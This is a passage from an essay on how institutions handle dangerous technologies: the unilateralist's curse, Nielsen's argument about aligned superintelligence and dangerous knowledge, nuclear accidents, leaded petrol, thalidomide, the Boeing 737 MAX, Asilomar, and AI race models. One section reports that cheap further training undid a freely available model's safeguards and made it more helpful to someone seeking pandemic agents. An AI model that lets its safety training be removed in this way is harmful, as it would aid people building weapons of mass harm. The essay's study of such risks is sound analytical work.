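A mistake like the one in Type 0 becomes more likely when many people can make it separately. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members want only the common good, where any member can take a step that would affect all the others. It shows that when each member acts on their own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is best for the group. This happens because everyone's estimate of the benefit contains some error, and the person who acts is usually the one whose estimate is too high.

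Suppose ten laboratories each know how to make a dangerous virus. Publishing the method would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35%. There is therefore a 65% chance that at least one publishes, and one is enough. In general, if n actors each have a chance p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that someone does is:

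1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the laboratories halve their error rate to 5%, the chance of publication is still 40%. If they cut it to 1% but the number of laboratories grows to a hundred, the chance is 63%, so the spread of the technology cancels almost all of the benefit of better judgment. These figures assume that the laboratories err independently. If they all relied on the same flawed study, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would be nearer to the 10% for one laboratory.

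Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts with a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less. By the same reasoning, a scientist who finds that she alone wants to publish should treat this as evidence that she is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in her position give weight to the group's judgment. Voting is one way to do this. If publication needed six votes out of ten, and errors were still independent, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall from 65% to about 1 in 7,000.

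In 1939, Szilard asked fellow physicists in several countries to withhold their results on chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. Biologists have shown more restraint with mirror bacteria. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of natural molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. According to *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), many of the scientists who had been pursuing parts of the work towards them jointly explained the dangers in *Science* and gave up the work.

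The actors in the model already care about everyone's losses, so moral hazard plays no part in their mistake. Fines and damages would do little beyond encouraging them to check their reasoning. A licensing board or an agreement among researchers could do much more, because it would take the decision away from the most optimistic individual. In the argument from incentives, checks usually work by changing what people stand to gain or lose, but some of the most useful checks here would change who decides.

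Collective decisions also produce errors. If any one of the ten laboratories could veto a publication, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they would block a useful discovery 65% of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to conformity on historical grounds, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that experience doesn't clearly support their principle. Much of what people now call progress began with dissidents whom their contemporaries would have stopped. This is a strong reason not to apply the principle to every controversial idea, but a weaker one where a mistake would be irreversible, because humanity has survived all its past unilateral mistakes and the worry is about one it would not survive.

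### Dangerous knowledge and aligned AI

Nielsen, a physicist, makes a related argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI), by which he means AI that can outperform people at virtually any cognitive task and also act in the physical world. Much AI safety research concerns alignment, or making systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Misaligned systems may be dangerous whoever owns them, but Nielsen thinks ASI would be dangerous even if developers solved alignment.

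Nielsen starts from the possibility that nature contains "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could kill most or all of humanity. Deep understanding of the world tends to serve both good and bad purposes. Quantum mechanics helped to produce semiconductors and much of modern biology, but it also led to nuclear weapons. A system that was extremely good at discovering useful truths would also discover dangerous ones. Its developers could train it not to share them, but armed forces and open-source groups would set different limits, and people can undo such training. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made a freely available model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

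Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, had programmes to develop chemical and biological weapons, and some of its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. Its attacks had limited success, partly because developing the weapons was difficult. Nielsen fears that ASI would give such groups the competence they have lacked. He also concludes that alignment research may do harm overall, since it makes ASI easier to sell and so brings it closer without making the world less vulnerable.

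Nielsen thinks the best reply is that society has other defences. Governments can control the equipment for making viruses, companies can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the police can watch groups like Aum. He agrees that responding to problems as they arise has worked for thousands of innovations, though it was a struggle with asbestos and leaded petrol. But he doubts institutions could keep up with discoveries at the speed ASI would allow. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their critics over much the same question, and the answer depends on forecasts of speed that nobody can yet check.

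Another reply is that developers could align an ASI with a broader principle, such as refusing to develop any technology that human institutions can't manage. Szilard saw the danger of a chain reaction years before anyone split uranium, and biologists saw the danger of mirror bacteria before anyone made them, so an ASI should be able to spot such dangers too. But one company's cautious system would not stop another company from building a less cautious one, so AI developers would face the same unilateralist's curse as laboratories.

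The argument therefore depends heavily on how many groups could have such a system. If only three companies could afford to build one, and none released a copy, a government could inspect all three. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate a short lag between private and freely downloadable models, which supports Nielsen's argument, although their estimate concerns systems well short of ASI. Nielsen's conclusion about alignment research is less convincing. He gives a plausible reason to think that this research speeds up development but does not measure by how much, and anyone who thinks that losing control of ASI is likely would accept some acceleration in return for a solution.

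Nielsen thinks the danger lies in knowledge, but much of his proposed remedy concerns incentives. Companies have a commercial reason to make their AI products behave well for users. They have much less reason to pay for preventing the spread of dangerous technologies, which benefits everybody but earns them nothing. People who work on such prevention usually receive less money and prestige than people who build models. On Nielsen's view, the best hope of coping with dangerous knowledge is for institutions to reward preventive work more.

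### The record of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons come closer to a black ball than any other real technology, and declassified documents show what happened when trained, closely supervised people handled them.

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, before anyone had built a fission bomb, Edward Teller raised the most extreme danger, that one might ignite the whole atmosphere. Physicists feared that the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse with each other, or with hydrogen from water vapour (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Each reaction would release more heat, which might spread the fire. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* retells Compton's later account of their talk, in which the two men also worried about hydrogen in the oceans.

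The project's calculations indicated that the air would not ignite. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three project scientists argued that heated air would always lose more energy through radiation than it gained from nuclear reactions, so the fire would die out. Where the physics was uncertain, they deliberately assumed the worst, for instance by exaggerating how readily nitrogen nuclei react. They still called for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". The report came a year after the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion.

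These scientists would have died with everyone else, and they looked hard for the danger. It is hard to think of an incentive that would have made them much more careful. But a few people, working in secret, decided what risk the rest of the world should run. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton told her he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had exceeded about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, denied that there was any such probability. If Buck's figure is right, Compton's limit allowed an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives among the 2.3 billion or so people alive in 1945, and nobody outside the project had agreed to it.

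American weapon designers got a later calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Bostrom, the designers had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only the lithium-6 in the fuel would add to the explosion. The other isotope, lithium-7, added even more, and the yield was 15 megatons, which the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) equates to 1,000 Hiroshima bombs. Kunkle and Ristvet's official history, *Castle Bravo* (2013), reports that fallout overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation and forced emergency evacuations of three atolls.

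Bostrom remarks that we were lucky the mistake was in the Bravo calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere. A similar mistake could undermine other reassuring analyses of extreme risks. Suppose experts calculate that a disaster has a one in a billion chance of happening, but one analysis in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and in those cases the true chance is one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times what the experts calculated, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that their analysis is flawed. Making the experts liable for a disaster might lead them to check more often, but it would not reveal a reaction that nobody had thought of.

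Incentives did affect other parts of the Bravo disaster. Before the first large hydrogen explosion, in November 1952, planners evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll, consulted oceanographers about a possible tsunami, and commissioned a study of whether dust from the blast could cool the Earth. Kunkle and Ristvet recount that the test left puzzlingly little measurable fallout, which may have made the next one seem less threatening. Then in August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb that an aircraft could carry, and the United States redirected the Castle tests towards getting a deliverable weapon into production as soon as possible. A slower programme might have measured how lithium-7 behaves before relying on it, though careful physicists could still have missed the problem. The islanders downwind, who bore the consequences, had no part in the decision to leave them there.

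An accident over North Carolina shows how close a weapon could come to exploding without anyone intending it. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs, each of about 4 megatons, broke up near Goldsboro after a fuel leak, and three of the eight crew died. During the breakup, one of the bombs went through most of the steps of a deliberate release. Parker Jones, a weapons safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded in a 1969 memorandum, which the government later declassified, that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe and that bombs of this model were not safe enough to carry on airborne alert.

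The last safeguard worked, but there are several safeguards so that they are not all needed at once. The bombs were over North Carolina because of the fear of a first strike, which is Bostrom's Type 2a problem. Airborne alert ensured that some bombers would survive a surprise attack, but Bostrom notes that it also increased the risk of accidental or unauthorised use.

Unauthorised use was a separate danger, and the United States was slow to guard against it. Members of Congress who toured European bases in late 1960 found that American control over some nuclear weapons there was very thin. President Kennedy did not order coded locks for nuclear weapons in NATO until June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160. Commanders wanted to prevent unauthorised firing, but they also wanted weapons that would always fire when ordered, and locks made that less certain. Submarine-launched missiles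 went for decades without a comparable lock that needed a code from outside the submarine; in a 1994 review, the Pentagon planned to add one by 1997. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, set the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied this.

Engineers could have supplied the locks, a technical safeguard, before the armed forces wanted them. A commander whose missiles failed in wartime would have failed at his main task, but his usual work gave him little reason to think about a rogue launch. This part of the nuclear record supports the argument from incentives much more strongly than the fuel leak and the lithium reaction do.

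### Normal accidents

Sociologists have argued over whether organisations can run such systems safely. Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, thought that some systems could not be run safely. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he classified systems by their complexity and their coupling. A system is complex, in his sense, if its parts can affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't easily see. It is tightly coupled if one failure leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to correct a problem. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures can combine and spread before the operators understand what is happening.

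Perrow called accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems "normal" because they follow from how the system works, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since each is another part that can interact with the rest. There is also no ideal way to manage such a system, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures, and an organisation can't fully have both. Perrow concluded that people should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, but could keep chemical plants and air traffic control and make them safer. His argument places the danger in the tools, since it would remain whoever was in charge.

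High-reliability theory began with researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who asked why some hazardous organisations had so few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. The leaders of these organisations gave safety a high priority and paid for backup equipment and for people to check one another's work. Crews trained constantly, and in an emergency whoever knew most about the problem took charge, regardless of rank. These practices seemed to let fallible people run dangerous systems reliably.

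In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested high-reliability theory against Perrow's theory, using declassified documents and interviews about American nuclear forces. He chose a case that looked favourable to high-reliability theory, because the forces had money, discipline and every reason to prevent an accidental nuclear war, and none had ever occurred. Serious failures even there would be strong evidence for Perrow's theory.

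During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, in Greenland, after a fire on board. Its crew had been watching the early-warning radar there so that, if commanders lost contact with the radar, they could tell a Soviet attack from a broken communications link. Sagan saw that this safeguard had created a new danger. If the bomber had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the crew at the same time, as they expected to in an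 attack.

Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured normal accident theory. La Porte objected that his group had never claimed that organisations could avoid all accidents. A defender of high reliability theory can also reply that none of these incidents led to a war, and that people or backup systems caught every one. But the absence of a war is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the chance of an accidental nuclear war had been 3.7% in every year since 1945, there would still have been about a 5% chance of eighty years without one. The record therefore rules out very high annual risks, but not lower ones that most people would still find intolerable.

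Sagan also attributed the failures partly to organisational interests. A commander who reported a near miss risked his career, so units had reason to hide mistakes or blame a junior operator. Senior officers could present a narrow escape as proof that the safeguards worked, and secrecy kept outsiders from questioning them. High-reliability theory relies on organisations learning from their errors, and these incentives made learning harder. Companies have the same principal-agent problem. Here the principals were Congress and the president, who could not see what their agents saw. Rewarding officers for reporting errors might have got the wiring at Volk Field fixed before anyone needed the alarm. It would have done less to reduce the danger at Thule, which came from a safeguard working as its planners intended.

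## Leaded petrol, thalidomide and the Boeing 737 MAX

Governments developed nuclear weapons in secret, but most technologies reach the public through companies that want to sell them. Leaded petrol, the sedative thalidomide and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner all went into use before anyone had properly checked that they were safe. In each case somebody raised doubts early enough that acting on them could have prevented much of the harm.

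### Leaded petrol

In 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol prevented engine knock, the premature ignition that limited engine power. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, note that alternatives such as ethanol were available but promised much less profit. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, GM's chemist Thomas Midgley calculated in 1923 that leaded petrol could take a fifth of the market and earn about $36m a year, and within a decade the profits were ten times his estimate.

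The first warning about leaded petrol came in 1922, before it went on sale, when the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. Clark knew that the army had considered the additive, tetraethyl lead, as a weapon. The Surgeon General asked GM whether it had thought about public health. Midgley replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and predicted that the average street would have too little lead to detect. GM then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test the additive on animals. In 1924 GM, DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive, and the new company could review and approve the Bureau's drafts.

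In October 1924, workers making the additive at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate. Within about a week, five had died and 35 more had severe symptoms. At least six others had died at a DuPont plant and at GM's laboratory in Dayton. Managers said the men had been careless or worked too hard. The day after the fifth death at Bayway, the Bureau of Mines published its finding that the animal tests showed no risk to the public.

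New York banned leaded petrol, its makers suspended sales, and the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) lists Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, as the first speaker after the officials. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an apparent gift of God. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had refused to work on the Bureau's study because GM was funding it. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

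A committee of seven experts then had about seven months to study a poison that Henderson expected to act over decades. Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), in *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities Appointed by the Surgeon General*, relied on examinations of about 250 drivers and garage workers in Ohio. They saw no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use might be more dangerous and urged the government to keep investigating. Sales resumed, and for several decades the industry conducted or paid for almost all the research.

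The most important of these scientists was Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, whose laboratory at the University of Cincinnati depended on money from the companies. He argued that everyone's body naturally contains some lead, that people excrete most of what they absorb, and that only those above a certain threshold fall ill. He concluded that anyone who wanted restrictions should first prove that ordinary exposure did harm. Kehoe helped to make the factories safer, and his demand for evidence was reasonable in itself, but his own laboratory did most of the research that could have met it. A company that may sell a product until somebody proves harm gains from every year in which nobody does the study, while a company that has to prove safety first has a reason to pay for the study at once.

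Independent evidence came late. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, contrasts Kehoe with Patterson, a geochemist who argued in 1965 that Americans' lead levels were typical of their time but far above natural levels. In 1979 Herbert Needleman published a study of lead in children's milk teeth. He compared 58 children with high lead levels in their teeth to 100 with low levels. None had obvious symptoms, but the high-lead group scored about four points lower on an IQ test, and none of the 39 other factors he examined explained the difference. Teachers who rated 2,146 children without knowing their lead levels also reported more inattention and other problems in children with more lead. Two psychologists later accused Needleman of misconduct, and official inquiries cleared him. His histories of this dispute are not neutral, since he was a party to it, but later studies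 confirmed his main finding.

The United States had begun removing lead from petrol before Needleman's study appeared, only partly for health reasons. New cars needed catalytic converters to meet limits on other pollutants, and lead ruins the platinum in them. The Oxford Lead Symposium explains that the Environmental Protection Agency also ordered reductions on health grounds, in case someone invented a converter that tolerated lead. The industry fought this order as far as the Supreme Court and lost. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer profited from the additive, and it needed unleaded petrol for its new cars. National surveys summarised in *Lead in petrol* (1990) show average blood lead falling from 1976 in step with the lead in petrol. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 99 years after Clark's warning, though some small aircraft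 still use it.

Leaded petrol supports the argument from incentives well. The companies made large profits while children all over the world were harmed, and no family could have shown in court that Ethyl had lowered their child's IQ by four points. The factory deaths, which were easy to trace, stopped production within months. But not everyone involved was calculating. Midgley had taken time off in 1923 to recover from lead poisoning, yet in October 1924 he washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters to show that it was harmless. He was so careless with his own health that making him liable for harm to others might have changed his behaviour little.

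### Thalidomide

Thalidomide allows a more direct comparison of institutions, because the drug was the same everywhere. Chemie Grünenthal began selling it in West Germany in October 1957. BBVA OpenMind reports that the company considered it safe because no dose had killed its test animals, none of which were pregnant. Germans could buy it without a prescription, and it became the country's second best-selling drug after aspirin. Doctors found that it relieved nausea in pregnancy. West Germany did not require an authority to approve a drug's safety before it went on sale.

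American law required a review, though a weak one. When Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had sixty days to object, or the drug would be approved automatically. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), supervisors gave the file to their newest reviewer, Frances Kelsey, because they expected sleeping pills to be easy to review. It was her second application.

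Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more, and each new submission restarted the sixty days. Then a letter in the *British Medical Journal* reported nerve damage in long-term users of the drug. Kelsey began to worry about pregnancy as well. In her memoirs, quoted in WTOP News' *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024), she recalled that a pregnant woman might take a mild sedative often, and that reviewers had started asking about the safety of all drugs for children. In November 1961, German doctors linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Grünenthal withdrew the drug that month, four years after launching it.

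Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the world total at more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, and the American total at about 17. Library and Archives Canada's *Frances Kelsey* gives an estimate of 115 for Canada, which had licensed the drug. Estimates for West Germany range from about 4,000 to 5,000.

| Country | Legal status | Estimated cases | Cases per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
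| West Germany | Sold without prescription from 1957 | 4,000–5,000 | 70–90 |
| Canada | On sale for about a year from 1961 | 115 | 6 |
| United States | Never approved; trial samples only | 17 | 0.1 |

At the West German rate, the United States would have had roughly 13,000 to 16,000 thalidomide cases. Prescribing habits also differed and nobody counted every case, but no plausible correction would remove a several-hundredfold difference.

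Some American babies were harmed because the law controlled the sale of drugs more tightly than their testing. Richardson-Merrell could send thalidomide to doctors "for investigational use" while the FDA was still deciding whether to approve it. Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* reported in 1962 that 1,231 doctors had received it, not the hundred or so that people had assumed. HuffPost's *When Mad Men Met a Sedative* cites a later count of about 2.5 million tablets, 1,267 doctors and 20,000 patients. The patients did not know they were part of a study. The company had told doctors they need not keep records, so the trial could get them used to prescribing the drug but reveal little about its safety.

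It is hard to say how much credit belongs to the institution rather than to Kelsey. Another reviewer might have let the sixty days run out, and the American rules would have done little good. Kelsey delayed the drug long enough for doctors in West Germany and Australia to discover the birth defects in their own patients. If every country had only waited, nobody would have learned anything from the delay. Only better tests would have helped, and some of those would have missed the danger too, because thalidomide does little harm to the offspring of rats.

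In 1962, the news about thalidomide helped Senator Estes Kefauver get a bill through Congress that had grown out of hearings on drug prices. According to Global Health NOW, the law made companies prove through well-controlled studies that a new drug worked, and report serious side effects afterwards. It also ended automatic approval and required doctors to obtain patients' consent to most trials. These rules put the burden of proof on the company, as Henderson had wanted for leaded petrol. They also slowed the approval of useful drugs, and a regulator who expects more blame for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one may be too slow.

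West Germany took longer to settle who should pay. Grünenthal agreed to give the victims 100m marks, and the criminal trial of its managers then ended without a verdict in 1970, when the oldest surviving children were about twelve.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing operated under much stricter rules than Grünenthal, in an industry where nobody can hide a disaster. Its rival Airbus had launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with more fuel-efficient engines. Boeing responded by putting larger engines on the 737, a 1960s design, and marketed the result as an update that pilots of the older model could fly with little extra training. The fullest account is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its Republican members called it "partisan"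 (Airline Weekly, *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*).

The larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing's engineers added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could keep forcing the nose down in normal flight. Most pilots didn't know that MCAS existed.

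Training was a large part of the reason. Airlines save money if their pilots can switch to a new model after a short computer course instead of flight simulator sessions. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1m for each MAX if its pilots needed simulator training. In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, so it would attract less attention from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and have less effect on training.

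The FAA delegated part of its work to Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the agency. One of them agreed with the plan to play down MCAS. In 2016, another raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but did not pass them on to the FAA. In a simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to recognise and respond to the problem, a delay he judged "catastrophic". Federal guidelines were based on a response time of four seconds. Boeing was not required to report the test and did not do so. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

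On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit realised what was happening and told the crew which switches to use. The captain didn't record this in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft, countered MCAS more than twenty times and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. FAA staff then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way and killed 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the model before the FAA did.

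Boeing lost far more than it saved by leaving out safeguards. In January 2020 it put the cost at over $18bn, mostly because it had to compensate airlines and slow its production. It later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot. Even if leaving these safeguards out at first had saved $500m, a company weighing just the money would have taken the gamble only if it put the chance of disaster below about 3%.

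This makes the MAX very different from leaded petrol. US agencies value a life at $10m, which puts the 346 deaths at about $3.5bn, and Boeing's own loss was several times that. Boeing was also rich enough to pay, so it was not judgment-proof. If the threat of loss were enough to make a company careful, Boeing should have been careful.

One possible explanation is that Boeing's managers had different incentives from the company. They answered for the schedule and the budget every month, while a crash was unlikely and might come after they had moved on. The two executives who had led the programme both had other senior jobs at Boeing by the time of the first crash. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, lost his job in December 2019 but left with about $62m in shares and pension benefits.

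Misjudgment explains other facts better. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would treat an MCAS failure like a familiar fault and deal with it in seconds. Anyone who believed that would see little danger in relying on one sensor. Even the staff who played down MCAS in 2013 to avoid the cost of training may have shared this belief and thought the training pointless. Muilenburg and his colleagues also left the aircraft in service after the first crash, despite the public scrutiny and although a second crash would obviously be ruinous for them as well as for Boeing. They seem to have believed that the new software would arrive in time.

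The two explanations work best together. At least some of Boeing's engineers were honestly mistaken about pilots, but the company had evidence against their view by 2016, and the people who had that evidence had little to gain by pressing the point. Raising the fine for a crash would have done little to change this. A rule requiring companies to report such test results to the FAA might have done more, because someone with no sales target to meet would have seen the evidence. The rule would still have depended on the FAA's managers, who had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

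The courts have done little to settle who was responsible. The Justice Department charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA, then agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and improved its compliance. On 5 January 2024, two days before that agreement expired, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Prosecutors decided Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In 2025, under President Trump, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. According to Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), the new deal included a $243.6m fine, $444.5m for the victims' families and $455m that Boeing had to spend on its own compliance and safety.

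O'Connor, who had written that Boeing's offence might be "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history", thought the deal was against the public interest but said he had no power to block it. An appeals court agreed in March 2026. In May it refused to hear the case again (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors charged only one Boeing employee, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

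Families have done better in civil courts. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that one jury awarded $29m over the death of a UN engineer. But Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, so these trials concern only the amount of damages. In an interview republished in Fraternité's *Le jury accorde 50 millions de dollars à la famille d'une femme*, the mother of another victim complains that this kept the court from asking who in the company was to blame. Corso (2026), in *Pension Funds Appeal Boeing Safety Suit To Del. High Court*, describes how three state pension funds that held Boeing shares tried to revive a lawsuit against the company's directors over what they told investors about safety. Such a suit is one of the few that could reach the managers themselves.

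### Choosing cases by how they ended

Correction took about fifty years for leaded petrol in the United States, four years for thalidomide in West Germany and two for the MAX. It came sooner where people could more easily trace the harm to the product. People remember these cases because they ended badly, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often hasty deployment does harm.

Suppose companies rush nine products in ten, and rushing has no effect on safety. About nine disasters in ten will still involve a rushed product, and investigators will usually find tight deadlines and ignored warnings. They might find the same behind products that worked, but nobody investigates those. To learn whether rushing makes products less safe, we would have to compare how often rushed and unrushed products fail.

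The comparison between countries avoids part of this problem because it includes places where thalidomide did little harm as well as places where it did a great deal. But thalidomide was chosen as a case because it was harmful, and the slowest regulator of a harmful drug will always look wisest. If the drug had saved lives, some people would have died because of the same sixty-day delays.

The opposite mistake, an alarm about a harmless product, is harder to study. The European Environment Agency's first volume of historical warnings, in 2001, contained only cases where authorities had acted too late. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable. The second volume, in 2013, included a review by Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted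 against a suspected risk and scientists were later highly confident that the risk did not exist. They collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms and found that only four qualified.

All four cases were American. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers and killed one, the government set out to vaccinate the whole population. It had vaccinated 40 million people when it became clear that no epidemic was coming, and the campaign led to some deaths. The other three cases were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, delays in allowing food irradiation, and extra planting of maize in 1971 against a crop disease that did not return. About a third of the 88 alarms concerned real risks, such as acid rain, and the evidence for another third was still unsettled. In most of the rest, either no regulator had acted or critics had considered only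 part of the risk.

Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent precaution. That conclusion depends heavily on their definition of a false alarm, because scientists can seldom be highly confident that something is harmless. They note that the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category. If we count only the cases they classed as real risks or false alarms, about one in eight was false, well above four in 88. Their definition also omits heavy regulation of a risk that is real but tiny, although *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) lists this among critics' concerns.

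The Cambridge Network objects to the list of unsettled cases, which it says includes mobile phones, power lines, genetically modified crops in general and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The objection is partly fair, though the chapter's text classes MMR as an alarm on which no regulator acted and reports that large studies found no link with autism. The definition also leaves out false alarms that do harm without any regulator acting on them, as when British parents stopped vaccinating their children during the MMR alarm.

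Neither side can easily count successful precautions. If every country had refused thalidomide in 1957, the birth defects would not have happened, and people might now cite the refusal as needless obstruction. A dangerous product that a company quietly abandons leaves even less evidence.

The best-known case of inventors restraining themselves concerns genetic engineering. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. Two years later other researchers found a much easier way to combine DNA from different species. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments until they could meet, and as far as anyone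 knows, everyone complied.

About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that increased with the estimated danger. The riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health made these principles binding conditions of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. Asilomar might therefore count partly as a false alarm by Hansen and Tickner's definition, although it delayed most of the research only briefly.

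Asilomar shows that inventors can agree to limit their work before anyone has been hurt, but conditions there were unusually favourable. The scientists and their technicians would have been the first to catch an escaped infection. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could be sued if someone fell ill, and most of the scientists depended on public grants that the government could withdraw. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union was soon using the new methods in a secret weapons programme.

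The scientists also had little money at stake. Berg later wrote that most of them worked for public institutions and could speak freely, while many of their successors worked for companies with commercial interests to protect. Genentech, one of the first companies to build a business on the technique, opened the year after the conference.

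## Models of the race to build advanced AI

AI companies have far more money at stake than the scientists at Asilomar had. Several researchers have built mathematical models of how such companies might behave. In each model, the players choose how fast to go or how careful to be, and the modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. These models can show which assumptions lead to a race and which would end one, but not whether real companies will race.

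### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest and simplest of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 causes a disaster 30% of the time, however careful the losing teams were.

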